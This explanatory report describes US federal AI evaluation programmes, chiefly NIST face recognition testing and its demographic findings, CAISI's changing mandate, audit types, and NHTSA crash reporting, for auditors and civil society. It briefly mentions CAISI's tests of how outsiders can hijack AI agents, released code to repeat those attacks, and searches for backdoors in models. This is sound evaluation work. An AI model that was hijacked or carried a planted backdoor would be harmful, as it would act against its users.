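# Federal evaluation programmes for AI and their value to independent auditors and civil society

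## Which federal bodies test AI, and what outsiders need from the results

Federal evaluation programmes for artificial intelligence (AI) are run or backed by the United States government and measure how well AI systems perform or what risks they carry. They include laboratory tests of face recognition software, crash reporting for automated vehicles and classified tests of hacking ability. Independent auditors and civil society both have a use for the results. Independent auditors are people or firms, separate from the developer, that check an AI system or its developer's practices against stated criteria. Civil society here means advocacy groups, journalists, academics and other non-commercial bodies.

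An evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks, or watches it at work, and scores what it does. It is easily confused with setting standards, auditing and regulating. Suppose a laboratory runs a face recognition program on 100,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people, and the program wrongly matches 50 of them. The error rate of 1 in 2,000 is a measurement, which doesn't establish whether the program is acceptable. A standard is an agreed document that fixes how to take the measurement or what value is acceptable, say 1 in 10,000. An auditor compares the measured value with the standard and reports that the program falls short. A regulation has the force of law, so a regulator can compel the vendor to take the test, or bar the sale of a program that fails. Most federal work on AI is measurement, with some drafting of voluntary standards.

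### The federal bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the US Department of Commerce, does much of the civilian testing of AI. It is not a regulator. NIST divides its AI work between two units, according to slides it prepared for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). One of them, the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), tests technologies, including face recognition. It also runs GenAI, a series of evaluations of systems that produce text, images, video and code, and ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which is meant to help organisations judge the good and bad effects of a system they deploy.

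The other unit is CAISI, the centre that assesses advanced AI models. It runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and it tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could help attackers as well as defenders. It also rapidly assesses new Chinese models and measures how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks for a user through other software. CAISI chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to national security agencies.

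The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, is to use a secret benchmark to determine which new models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The White House assigned it this task in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in the Department of Transportation, is the only regulator among these bodies. It can order companies to report crashes, so its data come from driving on public roads rather than from designed tests.

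### CAISI's names and mandate

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its work then as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

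On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) has him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST, became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, and received six duties:

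- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards;
- to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
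- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversary systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model);
- to coordinate evaluation methods and tests with other agencies, among them the intelligence services;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the core mission as continuing under a new name. MacKenzie is more convincing on dangerous capabilities, because CAISI's list of duties explicitly includes testing for them. But the list includes no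 duty to measure discrimination, consumer harm or effects on the public at large, so little in it obliges CAISI to answer a civil rights group's questions. Its emphasis on adversary systems also helps explain why so many of the centre's published assessments concern Chinese models.

CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The new term therefore covers the same systems.

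The exact date of that change is uncertain. The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch terms and leaves existing documents unchanged, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). NIST had edited its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, and the centre's new name appeared on 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The renaming therefore probably dates from the two weeks after the order.

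The centre's mandate has barely changed. NIST's current page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties as the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the page names "NIST staff" as the centre's partner on standards, where the 2025 text named the Information Technology Laboratory. For anyone looking up past evaluations, the centre's changes of name matter more than these changes of wording, because its news list at NIST has items under all three names.

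### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, and NIST says it is named in over 25 of them. The White House wanted NIST to support the science of measuring AI models, build and maintain evaluations related to national security, and publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to test AI systems themselves. It also called for agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations.

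Other provisions were narrower. NIST was to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its programme for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with an accompanying voluntary benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). It was also to bring together public, private and academic bodies in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The plan also called for a consortium to work on new measurement methods, and NIST has since announced one with six task groups on measurement science and evaluation.

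Two provisions affect outsiders more directly. The plan called for research on whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, with the evaluations to be published "as appropriate". Of the provisions NIST quotes in its slides, only this one mentions publishing test results for particular models. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST can still measure error rates for different groups of people, because the instruction applies to guidance, but it does little to encourage such work.

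### First-, second- and third-party audits

Audits are usually classified by who does the checking. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields, defines an audit as a comparison of performance with expected behaviour. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the product is examined by a customer or someone the customer hires, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. For example, a city might check a face recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the product, typically against standards fixed beforehand. The paper's examples of third-party auditors include a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its entry into Myanmar, and the Food and Drug Administration when it examines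 a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

The Facebook example shows a weakness in the label "third party", because the company chose the assessor. Raji and colleagues therefore also distinguish internal oversight, by people who have a job or contract with the company being examined, from external oversight, by people who have neither. A consultant paid by the company may count as a third party without being external. The same doubt applies to the outside auditors promised under the White House's accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

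There is evidence that an auditor's source of funding matters. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed internal researchers who had criticised large language models, and to the hiring-software firm HireVue, which controlled the publication of an audit it had commissioned and gave a conflicted account of the findings. Investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit groups avoid this conflict and have exposed many faulty systems, but by convention they do not count as audits. These investigators also lack the right of access to confidential material that official inspectors and financial auditors have.

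### What an auditor needs, and what a journalist needs

An auditor has to say whether a result is good or bad, and a single number is seldom enough to decide. If a hospital's transcription system gets 6% of words wrong, the figure means little until the auditor knows how other systems did on the same recordings. An auditor working for one client usually cannot produce this comparable baseline, but a federal laboratory that tests many products under the same conditions can.

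The auditor also needs to know which tasks the evaluator chose, what settings and tools the system had, how many attempts it got, and who or what marked the answers. Without these details, nobody can tell whether two scores differ because of the systems or because of the testing. Nobody can judge the test's validity either, meaning how well it measures what it is said to measure.

Auditors also need to know how many tasks each score is based on, because two percentages alone do not show whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range around the score that expresses its statistical uncertainty, runs from about 72% to 88%. A second model that solves 84 of another 100 such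 tasks may be no better. With 1,000 tasks for each model, the interval narrows to about 2.5 points on either side, and a four-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

Advocacy groups and journalists can use all of this, but they want to know about a product that a police force, a school or an employer has bought, so a result for an anonymous "System C" is of little help. They also need separate figures for the people they write about or represent, because an average can hide large differences between groups. Before 2019, as Raji and colleagues recount, NIST's regular face recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, and for years they did not reveal that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The tests were public and run by a body with no product to sell, but they still left out the figure that civil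 society most needed. The results also have to be public, because a reporter cannot print a finding covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

A developer's own score tends to fail on most of these counts. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. The claim includes no competitor's result for comparison and no margin of error, which even a perfect score needs. If a system made no mistakes in a hypothetical test of 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If only 30 of those trials involved people from one ethnic group, the error rate for that group could be around 10%. The claim also doesn't address how Clearview obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of legal action in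 California, Illinois and the European Union.

### Five questions to ask of any programme

Whether a federal programme does better than a developer's own figures depends on its design. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who must take part? Where testing is voluntary, a company with a poor product can stay away, and the published results will flatter the market. CAISI works by voluntary agreement. NHTSA can compel.

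2. Who holds the test data? Once test items are public they can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem known as contamination. An evaluator can prevent this with sequestered data, which it keeps from developers. The price is that outsiders cannot inspect the items either, and have to trust that they are sound.

3. What does the programme publish? The possibilities run from a full report on a named product to nothing. CAISI's agreements with AI companies, for instance, provide for confidential sharing of results so that the companies can improve their safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. That may make the models safer without telling the public anything.

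4. Who controls the tester? CAISI's recent history shows why this matters. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result. It does put the people who run the tests closer to the people who make AI policy, and an auditor who relies on the results should know that.

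5. Can an outsider check or reuse the result? Reading a score is one thing and running the test again is another. When the centre published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents, in January 2025, it also released its improved evaluation code, so that other researchers could repeat the attacks or try them on a model the government had never tested.

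## Face recognition testing with named public results

NIST has tested face recognition software since about 2000 and publishes the error rates under the developers' names. For most of that time the programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). According to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated 2025), it now has two parts. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies whose face is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses pictures of faces for other purposes, such as estimating a person's age or detecting whether someone has blended two faces into one.

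Until 2017, NIST ran a face recognition test every two to four years. It then began accepting software at any time because the technology was improving quickly and companies wanted more frequent results, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

### From submission to published result

Developers anywhere in the world can enter for free. The steps in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* are typical. A developer signs an agreement, fits its software to NIST's published interface, runs it through a validation package and sends it in encrypted. The software is already compiled, so NIST can run it but cannot see how it works.

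NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers tests of searches of large databases, requires each organisation to accept that NIST will publish all its results under its name. An organisation can withdraw without leaving a public record only before NIST receives its software.

NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its own computers as on the developer's. It then times the software, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. NIST withholds the test images from developers, and AITE, its newer programme for general AI models, also tests on unseen data. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the software may not learn from the images during the test or contact an outside server. If NIST catches software trying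 to make such a connection, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports.

A developer may submit only once every four months, partly to limit tuning to the test data. With daily submissions, a company could make small changes, keep those that raised its score, and so fit its software to test images it had never seen.

NIST updates its reports whenever it finishes testing a new algorithm, so that readers can compare it with the others. An auditor can read the public test plan but cannot repeat the test, because NIST keeps the images private and has promised not to share the software with third parties without permission.

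### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares that both photographs show the same person. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the proportion of comparisons between *different* people that the software wrongly accepts.
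- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the proportion of comparisons between two photographs of the *same* person that it wrongly rejects.

The system's owner chooses the threshold. Raising it lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither figure means much without the other. The trade publication Biometric Update reported both rates for a middling entry, Iris ID's software, in its March 2026 article *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The software failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs in one category of border photographs, at a threshold that falsely matches one in a million pairs of different people.

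Developers use different scales for their scores, so NIST makes them comparable by working out how often pairs of strangers would score as high. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, gives an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Software that NEC submitted in 2014 gave the photographs a score that 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would reach, which is too weak to count as a match. Idemia's 2024 software gave them a score that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs would reach.

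False non-matches and false matches harm different people. A false non-match may lock someone out of their phone, and a second attempt often fixes it. A false match can let an impostor through a door or, in a police search, lead police to an innocent person.

### Searching a large database

One-to-one verification compares one face with another, while one-to-many identification compares a face with every face in a database, which gives the software many more chances to make a false match.

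If a system with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 searches a database of one million photographs for a man who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 10. If he belongs to a group with ten times that rate, the expected number is about 100.

The figure of 100 assumes the people in the database are from the man's group. False matches mostly occur between people of similar origin. In Grother's slides, the rate between young men born in Poland and young men born in Ghana was about one in a million or less. If the man's group made up only a tenth of the database, its members would account for about 10 false matches. So a group that is over-represented in police photographs will get more false matches even if the software treats every group alike. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the live results page on differences between groups, has a similar warning that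 one-to-many searches magnify these effects when the affected group is in both the database and the searches.

In practice, the owner of a large database would set a much stricter threshold. With a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, the same search would produce 0.01 false matches on average, and about 1% of such searches would return somebody. NIST calls that percentage the false positive identification rate (FPIR). For a group with ten times the false match rate, it is

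1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

This formula treats the comparisons as independent. It also fails for search software that does more than run a million one-to-one comparisons and sort the scores, so NIST tests one-to-many software separately.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to review. Every search for someone who isn't in the database therefore produces false candidates, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. In his slides, Grother describes the mistaken arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in this context, and warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces. NIST's error rates for the software do not cover this human review.

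### The 2019 study of demographic differences

The programme's best-known result dates from December 2019, when *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from visas, immigration benefit applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the team used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

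False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates on East Asian faces, so training data probably explains part of the pattern. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the oldest and youngest people had more than the middle-aged.

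False negative rates followed a different pattern. In the mugshots they were lowest for Black people, though the researchers warned that the time between photographs might explain this. In the lower-quality border photographs they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Whether the algorithms were less accurate on Black faces therefore depends on the type of error and on the photographs.

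Academic researchers often adjusted the threshold to reach a chosen false match rate, then compared how many genuine pairs the software missed in each group. Doing this separately for each group hides any difference in false matches. A real system normally has one threshold for everybody, so Grother and colleagues instead held the threshold fixed and reported both false matches and missed matches.

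Most one-to-many algorithms showed similar differences, but the researchers detected no difference in false positives for a few, including ones from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba. The one-to-many tests used a single FBI set of 1.6 million mugshots, according to NIST's news release, so they are weaker evidence about airports or street cameras.

Before its 2019 study, NIST had reported group differences for one-to-one software since 2017, using smaller sets of photographs. The 2019 study was much larger and was the first to cover one-to-many searches. Raji and colleagues' remark that NIST's regular tests did not measure group differences before 2019 therefore needs qualifying.

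### More recent results

Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that NIST planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. The *FRTE Demographics* page does something close to this. It divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. For each named one-to-one algorithm, its table gives the lowest and highest false match rates among these groups, and the ratio between them, at a threshold that gives 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. A civil rights group can look up a product there without the vendor's help. NIST last updated the table in March 2025.

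False match rates still differ widely by region of birth. Grother's slides from June 2026 include figures for one algorithm from Innovatrics, which Biometric Update counted among the most accurate companies in March. At a single threshold, the false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for those born in Eastern Europe. It was about fifteen times higher for those born in West Africa (about 1 in 1,550) and South-East Asia (about 1 in 1,600).

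The slides also include a one-to-many test in which the software returned a false match in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women, about eighty times the rate for Eastern European men (about 1 in 1,300). The threshold should nominally have produced a false match in 1 of 500 searches.

Overall accuracy has improved greatly. Grother said that a search succeeds every time if the software is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, and the stored photograph is not too old. The new photograph must also be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems. These conditions are demanding, and the claim covers only missed matches.

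NIST tested Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm on 3.8 million searches of a database of 1.6 million air travellers. Among people whose first photograph was taken in their early teens, the algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years later. Clearview's claim of perfect accuracy is based on a different test, but a reporter who receives such a claim can compare it with NIST's figures.

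### How people use the results

Academic and advocacy work helped bring about the 2019 study. Grother and colleagues cited a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition as part of their motivation. They also complained that critics had relied on two well-known studies of software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from face recognition. The NIST figures gave critics evidence about face recognition itself.

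Journalists reported the findings widely and sometimes simplified them. FedScoop's *NIST confirms that facial recognition doesn’t work equally well for all* quoted Grother's warning that generalisations across algorithms are usually incorrect, but its next line said that "the algorithms" misidentified people of colour more than white people. That was true of most of the algorithms, though not of some of the best.

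In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, pointed to "undetectable" differences between demographic groups in the most accurate technologies and concluded that they put claims of inherent bias in doubt. This is a fair reply to the claim that no face recognition software can treat groups alike, but it doesn't help someone subject to one of the many algorithms with a large gap between groups.

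A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would have barred Chinese and Russian companies from the test, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. The ban would have left outsiders with less information, because Chinese developers have been among the leaders and American buyers could no longer have compared them with domestic suppliers.

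Buyers can use the tables to draw up a shortlist or decide when to upgrade. The Security Industry Association says that key US government programmes use the most accurate technologies. In his slides, Grother calls old algorithms a risk, recommends contracts that let the customer replace them, and states that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement.

Vendors' marketing tends to blur that distinction. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in "most of the tested scenarios" for one-to-many search, including one with a database of 12 million people. It added that its "Top Tier" result for fairness meant users could be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST did not test compliance with any regulation. Eleven months earlier, ROC (2025) had presented itself as the leading American-made option. NIST ranks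 software on many kinds of photograph, so several companies can truthfully claim to rank first, especially if they compare themselves only with vendors from their own country.

NIST's defence against this is mostly contractual. The 2021 agreement obliges companies that use their results to add a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse any product. IDEMIA's release doesn't include it. The public tables are a better defence because they also list products that did badly. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported in January 2026 that the new version of Entrust's Onfido software had climbed from 289th to 178th place in one category. A customer who had read only about the "major gains" could look up the rank in the tables.

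### Photographs of people who never agreed

The people in the 2019 photographs had been arrested, applied for a visa or an immigration benefit, or crossed the American border. None of them was photographed to help companies improve face recognition. NIST (2019) also used more sensitive images from child exploitation cases, presumably because investigators want software that can identify victims. The children in those images cannot have consented.

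Grother and colleagues answered that agencies had collected all four sets of photographs for authorised travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. This addresses the authority to take the pictures but doesn't establish consent to a second use. Sequestering the images does reduce the harm, because developers never receive them and can't train on them. The people shown are therefore much less exposed than those whose pictures appear in public training sets.

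A rough calculation suggests that another possible defence, that no group of volunteers could be large enough, is only partly true. To show that a false match rate is probably below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million comparisons without a false match. A group of 2,500 volunteers can supply 3.1 million pairs, although these overlap and so contain less information than independent pairs. Fifty such groups would need 125,000 volunteers, which is expensive but conceivable.

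Ageing is harder to study with volunteers. The mugshots in NIST's 2019 one-to-one test covered 17 years, and a new panel of volunteers would take just as long to produce the same evidence. There is therefore a strong case for using government photographs to study ageing, and a weaker one for using them to study differences between groups.

### Voluntary entries and prototype software

No law or programme rule requires vendors to take part, and those that do can choose what to submit. A vendor may submit its best algorithm and sell a cheaper one. The 2021 agreement explicitly allows software that is not in production or on sale, and Grother and colleagues described the 2019 entries as prototypes.

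The public results also omit some failures. If software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST asks for a better version and posts no results for the first, though it reserves the right to report that slow software failed to finish. The main results page lists only a developer's two latest algorithms, and older reports go into an archive. NIST also requires high accuracy in one-to-one tests before it accepts software for one-to-many tests, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test*.

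The Security Industry Association replied that weak entries are less likely to end up in use, which may be right on average. The one-to-one table includes more than 350 algorithms, many of them mediocre. Neither point helps a buyer who doesn't know which version a supplier is offering. The buyer can ask the supplier for the name and date of its NIST entry, and for written confirmation that the product contains the same algorithm.

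The same algorithm may do worse outside the laboratory. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The 2019 demographic study used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Poor pictures cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother's slides, for example, include a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a different person.

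NIST has partial answers to this. It tests software exactly as submitted because customers normally use it without retraining, and it has added harder material, including border photographs and video. The 2019 study found raised false positive rates in high-quality portraits too, so better cameras alone will not remove the differences between groups. However, Grother and colleagues told system owners to "know their algorithm" by using their own images to test the software they run, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory.

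### A test of the software British police use

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), NIST's British counterpart, has done this kind of work for the police. Its study for London's Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023) examined face recognition in an operational setting, including live scanning, later searches of stored images, and checks that an individual officer starts. A second NPL study, of the Police National Database, had much greater consequences.

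That database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Police forces across the country search it about 25,000 times a month, using pictures from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* identifies the software as Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The Home Office and police bodies commissioned the test in winter 2023 to help forces understand and reduce bias, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

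The NPL found a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. At those rates, 1,000 searches for Black people who were not in the database would wrongly return someone about 55 times, compared with 0.4 times for white people. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) added that the problem arises "on some settings", so the figures apply to a particular configuration, not to every use of the software.

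A ratio of 100 or more is in line with the worst gaps in NIST's 2019 study. The NPL tied such a gap to a named version of the software, a particular database and settings that the police could use. A casual reader would not have suspected this gap from Cognitec's position in NIST's tests. Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing* describes how the company had advertised its NIST results. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* listed it among the vendors with exceptional performances. NIST may well have tested different versions, and the praise concerned overall accuracy, so a good ranking was poor evidence that the police system treated people alike.

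The British test was weaker than NIST's in one respect, because the customer controlled publication. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public did not see the report until 4 December 2025. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the next day by the ICO, the data protection regulator, a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

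Documents obtained by journalists suggest that the delay mattered. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that police forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, because it also produced fewer potential suspects. Once the figures were public, the regulator demanded urgent clarification from the Home Office. Police and crime commissioners also criticised the bias, which *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, called a "concerning in-built bias". The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

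## Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has required named companies that make or run automated vehicles to report certain crashes under an instruction called the Standing General Order. Reporting is compulsory, unlike entry to NIST's face recognition tests. The companies write the reports themselves, and NHTSA publishes most of what they send.

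The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the same engineering scale) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

### Which crashes companies must report

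The order names 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm. Car owners and unlisted companies have no duty to report. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

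| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, air bag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | 15th of the next month | No report |

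The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. By contrast, NIST's guidance on monitoring AI systems in use is voluntary.

### The June 2025 amendment

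These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Previously, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA also stopped requiring most duplicate crash reports.

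Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objected that the new version left out some crashes and did little about underreporting by companies. The longer deadline has almost no effect on outsiders, because NHTSA only publishes the data monthly. The narrower scope matters more, because it may be the reason a company's count fell after June 2025. Anyone plotting a trend across that date has to restrict it to crashes that both versions cover.

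The order's third amendment runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so the order still applies in December 2026, although Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gave April 2026 as its expiry date. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA answered fourteen public comments, kept the order unchanged and said it was planning to make the order permanent by regulation.

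### Inside the public file

NHTSA publishes three spreadsheets: one for automated driving systems, one for Level 2 systems, and one for crashes where the company did not report which type was on. The columns include the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, and a written account called the narrative. To protect privacy, NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

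Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential:

- the name of the software version;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions the company designed the system for;
- the narrative, in which the company must mark the specific words it wants to hide.

A company has to support its request for confidentiality with a letter. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel decides on the request, so the public can't see it while a request is pending, just as if the request had been approved.

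These fields contain much of what an investigator would want to know. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used the filings to identify three more fatal crashes in which a Tesla system was reported as on. Their headline, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, does not specify which system it was. They asked how much the public can learn from redacted records.

For robotaxis, redaction has been less of an obstacle. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined Level 4 crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Nearly all the narratives had something blacked out, and some were blank. Even so, only 2 of 977 incidents had too little text for the researchers to judge how serious they were. The study did not cover Level 2 vehicles, so it does not show whether the same is true of Tesla's reports.

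Each row in the file is a report, and one crash can have several. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that they described 977 incidents. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported each Cruise crash, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers had repeated Waymo's reports. NHTSA provides an incident number for matching reports, but the researchers found that it was specific to the company rather than the crash. NHTSA warns that the number may also be wrong when other details are missing.

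Companies correct a report by later filing a new version under the same report number, so a careful user keeps only the latest version. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems. A company must file an update when it learns something materially new about one of nine listed items, such as the severity of an injury, but it has no duty to seek out new information. If an injured person dies in hospital weeks later and the company never learns of it, the report will still list an injury.

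Some companies also learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and knows about an impact almost at once. The maker of a privately owned car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often.

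### Crash counts without miles

Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports 12. If the first company's cars drove 60 million miles and the second's drove 3 million, the first had one crash per million miles and the second had four. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so readers can't tell from the file alone which company had the lower crash rate.

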